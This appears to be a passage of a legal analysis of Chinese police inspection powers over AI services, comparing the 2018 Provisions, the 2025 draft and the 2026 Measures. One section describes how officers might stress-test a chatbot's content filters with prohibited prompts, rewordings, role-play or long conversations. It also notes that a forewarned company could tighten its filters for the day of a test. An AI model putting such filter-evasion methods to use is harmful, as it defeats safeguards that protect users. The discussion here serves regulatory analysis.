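The MPS published two sets of national figures on AI services in July 2026. On 9 July it announced that police had security-tested more than 1,500 AI applications since the start of the year and had more than 30,000 information security risks fixed, according to Legal Daily's *今年以来全国公安机关共查处网络谣言案8000余起* (2026). That is about 20 risks per application.

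Two weeks later, ministry officials told a press conference that police had inspected AI application services more than 600 times in the first half of the year. Police had taken enforcement action more than 30 times, through warnings, correction orders and shutdowns (Wang 2026, *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起*). The ministry was also monitoring large models for security risks and notifying their operators.

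These numbers show that police inspection of AI services had become routine by 2026. The ministry did not say which legal powers the police used for the tests or the inspections, or how the two totals related. The phrase "information security risks" (信息安全风险) is the wording of Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. In Chinese regulation, information security often includes harmful content, so the tests may have gone beyond the vulnerability checks that Article 16 of the 2018 Provisions allowed.

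Police have published much less about individual companies. On 15 September 2025 they reported a penalty against a technology company that supplied data for training AI models. The company had processed faces and other biometric information without first assessing the effect on the people concerned, a step the Personal Information Protection Law requires. Police found the violation during that year's national network protection campaign, punished the company under that law and ordered it to correct the problem. As Merits & Tree summarise it, the notice does not name the company, give its location, state the type of penalty or cite the 2018 Provisions. The ministry's 2026 figures do not cite the Provisions either.

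Police did not need AI-specific rules to reach training data in this case. The company sold data to developers and, as far as the notice shows, did not offer the public a chatbot, so the Interim Measures may not have applied to it. Merits & Tree's commentary relies on Article 55 of the Personal Information Protection Law and does not discuss which inspection power the police used.

The CAC was more open about its own cases. In September 2025 it published ten enforcement cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. One involved the Zhejiang face-swapping app, whose operator had neither carried out a security assessment nor clearly labelled the app's output. The CAC had app stores remove it, citing the algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules as well as the 2018 assessment rules. In November it issued warnings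 and correction orders and ordered app-store removals over missing AI labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

The next month, Chongqing's internet regulator announced penalties against an AI platform that lacked the required security and content-moderation systems and whose chat function had produced prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Police could have checked for the same failings under Article 10 of the 2018 Provisions, so the two authorities' work overlapped.

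Most AI cases that police publicised were against people who had misused the technology. According to Wang, police handled more than 170 cases of online rumours made with AI tools in the first half of 2026 and took action against more than 190 people. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) reports that police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 deepfake face videos to defeat facial recognition checks. Police brought such cases under their powers to investigate crimes and public-order offences, which they could use without a right to inspect the company that supplied the AI tool.

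## What replaced the Provisions in October 2026

The Ministry of Public Security took comments on its draft replacement rules from 29 November to 28 December 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Public Security opened consultation on draft Measures* records. It promulgated the final text on 6 August 2026, according to Mok, and published it the next day. The 2026 Measures, the ministry's Order No. 176, took effect on 1 October. They have 23 articles, as the draft did, compared with 29 in the 2018 Provisions.

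In its announcement of the final text, the Ministry of Public Security said the lists of inspection targets and checks needed revising because China had passed the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law since 2018. Those laws took effect on 1 September and 1 November 2021, according to Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* (2026). For about five years, police therefore used an inspection procedure that predated two of the main laws on data.

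The table compares the 2018 Provisions with the draft that the Ministry of Public Security released for comment. The ministry changed some of these points in the final text, particularly those on frequency and coordination.

| Point | 2018 Provisions | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whom police can inspect | Internet service providers and network-using units | Also network operators, critical infrastructure operators, the firms that build and maintain their networks, suppliers of network products and services, data processors and personal information processors |
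| Duties they check | Cybersecurity | Network security, information security and data security |
| Police level for a visit | County or above | County or above |
| Police level for remote tests | County or above | Prefecture-level city or above for vulnerability probing and penetration tests |
| Notice of a remote test | To the company or by publication | To the company, for penetration tests, probing and content-screening tests |
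| Frequency | No rule | One visit a year to higher-grade networks and critical infrastructure |
| Other regulators | Police notify them of serious risks | Standing cooperation, with joint inspections where suitable |
| Special inspections | Major cybersecurity defence tasks | Major security tasks of any kind |

### Companies that only handle data

Article 6 of the draft named network operators, which removed most of the doubt about whether the rules covered companies that merely use a network. It also named data processors. In Chinese law, a data processor is an organisation that decides for itself why and how it handles data, unlike in Europe, where the term means a contractor working on someone else's instructions. The final Measures also cover data processors and personal information processors. According to USITO, they also cover critical infrastructure operators and suppliers of network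 products and services.

This matters for AI because much of the industry never deals with the public. A firm that collects or annotates training data is a data processor even if it has no app, and a laboratory training an unreleased model probably is too. The Generative AI Interim Measures exclude such a laboratory, but the 2026 Measures apply whether or not it offers a public service, so police can now use their ordinary inspection procedure to check how it protects its data.

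The kind of duty police can check has changed less. According to Mok, the final Measures cover obligations "specified in laws and regulations", a phrase that normally excludes departmental rules, so police still cannot check duties found only in the AI rules. It was previously unclear whether they could check the State Council's requirement to keep training data secure, but now they can, because the Measures add data security.

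### Patrols, scans and penetration tests

The 2018 Provisions included one remote inspection method, a test for vulnerabilities. Article 4 of the Ministry of Public Security's draft replaced it with a wider set of methods, divided into two levels.

The lower level is the online patrol (线上巡查). Police may look through what a company publishes online, test its ability to screen content, or scan its systems for vulnerabilities, as long as the method does not endanger security. If a patrol finds a risk, police must follow up offline, for instance by visiting the company. The draft did not reserve patrols for any level of police. It required advance notice only for the content-screening test.

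The upper level consists of vulnerability probing and penetration testing. Only police at prefecture-city level or above may carry them out remotely, and the draft excluded critical information infrastructure, meaning networks whose failure could seriously harm national security or public welfare. Police must tell the company the time and scope beforehand, with three days' notice under the final Measures, and must not disrupt its systems. Under the old rules, a company had to watch for a public announcement, which is no longer necessary.

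For simple scans, though, the draft was looser than the 2018 Provisions. The Provisions required some form of notice for every remote test, but the draft required none for a scan carried out as part of a patrol. The draft also never explained how a "scan" (漏洞扫描) differs from "probing" (漏洞探测), and the two overlap a good deal in ordinary technical use. The distinction determines which police may act and whether the company is told beforehand.

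Article 12 of the draft let officers carry out vulnerability probing, penetration tests and other technical testing during on-site visits, which county-level police can make. The ministry's announcement of the final text applies the prefecture-level rule to remote testing. On that wording, a county bureau that could not test a company's network remotely might still be able to do so on the company's premises. The exclusion for critical infrastructure also appeared only in the article on remote tests.

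The draft added some protection against the outside firms that police hire. The bureau had to report the arrangement to the police one level up, check the backgrounds of firms and staff involved in probing or penetration tests, and manage their security throughout. Afterwards the firms had to hand over what they had collected, or delete it if the police told them to. The police still had no deadline for deleting anything, and the inspected company still did not sign the record of a remote test.

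### Testing what a chatbot will say

The draft did not define the content-screening test (信息审核能力测试), so what follows is inference. On a social network, police could post banned material from a test account and see whether moderators caught it and how quickly. A chatbot has few posts to moderate, so the obvious equivalent would be to enter prompts on prohibited subjects and record whether the service refuses, gives a filtered reply or produces the banned content. Officers could also try rewordings, role-play or a long conversation, since filters that stop direct questions often miss indirect ones.

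Advance notice matters more for a chatbot than for a website. A company that knows the date and scope of a test can tighten its filters for the day, and the results would then show how the service performs when the company has been warned. Police could avoid this by treating their prompts as an ordinary patrol, which needs no notice. The boundary between a patrol and a test is fairly clear for a website, where police patrol by reading what is already there and test by planting material. But a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it, so almost any check of its content involves a prompt. The draft gave no guidance on whether a few questions typed by an officer would count as a patrol or a test.

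It also set no pass mark. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently at different times, and even a well-protected one will sometimes fail. One bad answer in a thousand might count as a risk to fix or as a breach of the duty to guard against banned content. If it counted as a risk, police would go to the premises under the patrol rules, where they could read and copy related material, which could include the company's filtering rules and logs.

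### The algorithm check

Article 7 of the draft listed 11 things for police to check. Most came from the 2018 list, with additions on critical infrastructure, repairing known vulnerabilities, and data and personal information. The ninth item, also new, was whether the company had met its responsibility for algorithm security as the law requires and had set up management systems and technical measures for algorithm recommendation (算法推荐).

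The item closely follows the language of the 2022 algorithm recommendation provisions, which define algorithm recommendation to include generative and synthetic algorithms. Police who use that definition can apply both halves of the check to a chatbot or image generator. Under the everyday meaning, software that picks the next video or product, a chatbot would mostly fall outside the second half. Police could still rely on the first half alone, since responsibility for algorithm security is not confined to recommendation.

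An inspection on this point would probably begin with the company's algorithm filing, its internal rules, the name of the person responsible and the results of its regular reviews. It is uncertain how much further officers could go. The draft let them question managers, copy related information and check how technical protections were working, which could include a demonstration of the filters. "Other technical testing" might include running a set of prompts through the model. The draft does not mention source code or model weights.

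The draft covered duties in laws and regulations, but the fullest account of algorithm security duties is in the 2022 provisions, a departmental rule. A company could therefore argue that the check covers only the algorithm duties in higher-ranking law. I don't expect that argument to persuade an inspecting officer, because the ministry expressly included the subject in its list, but it might matter in a later challenge to a penalty. The draft set no fine for this check and referred police to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other laws and regulations.

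The final Measures seem to keep the check. MLex lists algorithms among the matters subject to inspection under the new rules, and the trade news site ChinaTechNews, in *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026), counts 11 inspection areas in Article 7, the same number as in the draft. Neither quotes the item, so its wording may have changed. If the word "recommendation" was removed, the check would plainly cover every kind of model. The ministry's announcement does not mention algorithms.

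ChinaTechNews reports that city-level police may carry out "algorithm auditing" remotely. However, the draft named only vulnerability probing and penetration testing at that level, and the ministry's announcement names the same two. The site may have mistakenly combined the algorithm check with the testing power.

### From a yearly visit to a cap

The largest known difference between the draft and the final text is how often police visit. The draft required at least one on-site inspection a year of every critical infrastructure operator and every operator of a network at grade three or above under the multi-level protection scheme. It also allowed special inspections when necessary. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, the final Measures instead cap routine visits at one.

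ChinaTechNews reports that, for networks at grade three or above, police will also reuse the results of other ministries' inspections from the same calendar year. A large AI service with systems in those grades could therefore meet the police requirement with another regulator's inspection. The cap probably leaves room for non-routine visits, such as a special inspection before a major event or a follow-up to something found on an online patrol.

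The State Council's 2025 limits on inspections of businesses are a plausible cause of the cap. The Ministry of Public Security does not cite them in its announcement, but it gives the same aim of reducing the burden on companies. Other regulators were also limiting that burden. Under data security risk assessment rules from June 2026, agencies share their yearly inspection plans to avoid duplication and may not charge for inspections, as Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* explains. This does not prove that the State Council's limits led to the cap, but it makes it less likely that the ministry changed its mind for purely internal reasons.

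The final text also goes further than the draft on coordination. The draft required police to set up a cooperation mechanism with other regulators and to hold joint inspections when circumstances suited. Under the final Measures, police must notify the CAC and the industry regulator before an on-site inspection in the sector concerned, and should inspect jointly where possible. This takes place under the national coordination mechanisms for network and data security, and does not give the CAC a veto over inspections.

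The cyberspace authorities enforce many of the same duties as the police. Jin Xin describes a Beijing company whose app recorded which other apps its users installed and removed, even while running in the background. The app also used storage permissions it did not need when users uploaded AI avatars. The cyberspace authorities warned and fined the company under the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Police could now inspect for the same violations.

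Even with fewer visits, police may not inspect less. The ministry encourages them to use online patrols because these disturb businesses less, and its announcement mentions no limit on how many they may run. Most checks on a chatbot could move online, since anyone can question it from anywhere.

The draft kept the 2018 list of priority inspection targets, which included services less than a year old, and added companies that had suffered a data security incident. The ministry's announcement does not mention priority targets, so it is unclear whether the final Measures kept the rule on new services. A company launching a chatbot would be prudent to assume that the service will still be a priority for inspection in its first year.

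### Letters, notices and interviews

The draft dropped the 2018 timetable for re-inspection and added several formal steps for risks that did not yet amount to a violation.

A county-level bureau could send the company an advisory letter (公安提示函) urging it to take precautions. A city-level bureau could write to the industry's regulator, pressing it to supervise the sector more closely. Provincial police could issue a public notice about a type of risk without naming a company. If city police found that several chatbots in their area leaked other users' conversations, for example, they could write to the regulator, and the province could then warn the public. For serious risks in higher-grade networks, critical infrastructure or important data, police also had to inform the industry regulator and the CAC.

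Formal interviews (约谈), in which officials summon a company and tell it what to put right, were for larger risks or incidents. Only provincial police could summon a company's legal representative or head to discuss network or information security, but county police could summon an organisation or individual to discuss data security or personal information. A county bureau could therefore hold the interview itself if it was worried about an AI company's training data, but would need the province to act if it was worried about the company's chatbot's answers.

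The ministry confirms in its announcement that the final Measures include advisory letters, orders to correct, and penalties. The announcement does not mention interviews or public notices. An advisory letter carries no fine, but a company that ignored one would find it harder to claim later that it did not know about the risk.

### Higher fines and new article numbers

The penalties come from national law, and the most important of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law, changed nine months before the Measures took effect. It gained one article near its beginning and another, on AI, at Article 20, so the numbers of many later articles rose by two. The article on multi-level protection went from 21 to 23, emergency plans from 25 to 27, and the penalties for neglecting either duty from 59 to 61. The article on the roles of the CAC and the police went from 8 to 9 in the translation by CSET, a research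 centre at Georgetown University.

As a result, older documents are easy to misread. For instance, the penalty scale from Beijing's police bureau uses the old article numbers and fines, and it predates the power to fine a company immediately for failing to protect its network.

Fang Yu, in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, describes the larger increases. The top fine for critical infrastructure operators rose tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million yuan. A leak of a large amount of data is now a violation with its own penalties, including when it results from malicious programs, security defects or vulnerabilities. Platforms face heavier liability if they fail to look for banned content or to cooperate with regulators. The provision on leaks may matter more to AI companies, because few of them are likely to count as critical infrastructure and a single flaw could expose all the private conversations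 a chatbot provider holds.

According to the Library of Congress, the amendment also extended the law's reach abroad. But the draft Measures tied visits to the place where a company mainly does business, so the amendment gives police no obvious way to inspect a foreign developer with no operation in China.

Local police were already using the new article numbers before the Measures took effect. In July 2026, officers from Jimei, a district of Xiamen, reviewed legal compliance with technology managers from eight important companies in one neighbourhood, according to ChinaTechNews in *China Tightens National Sovereignty and Cyber Defenses Through Localized Inspections* (2026). They concentrated on Articles 23, 27 and 61, which set general security duties that apply to AI companies as they do to others. The ministry's count of inspections of AI services is for the first half of 2026, so it also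 reflects the old procedure and does not cover police use of the new one since October.
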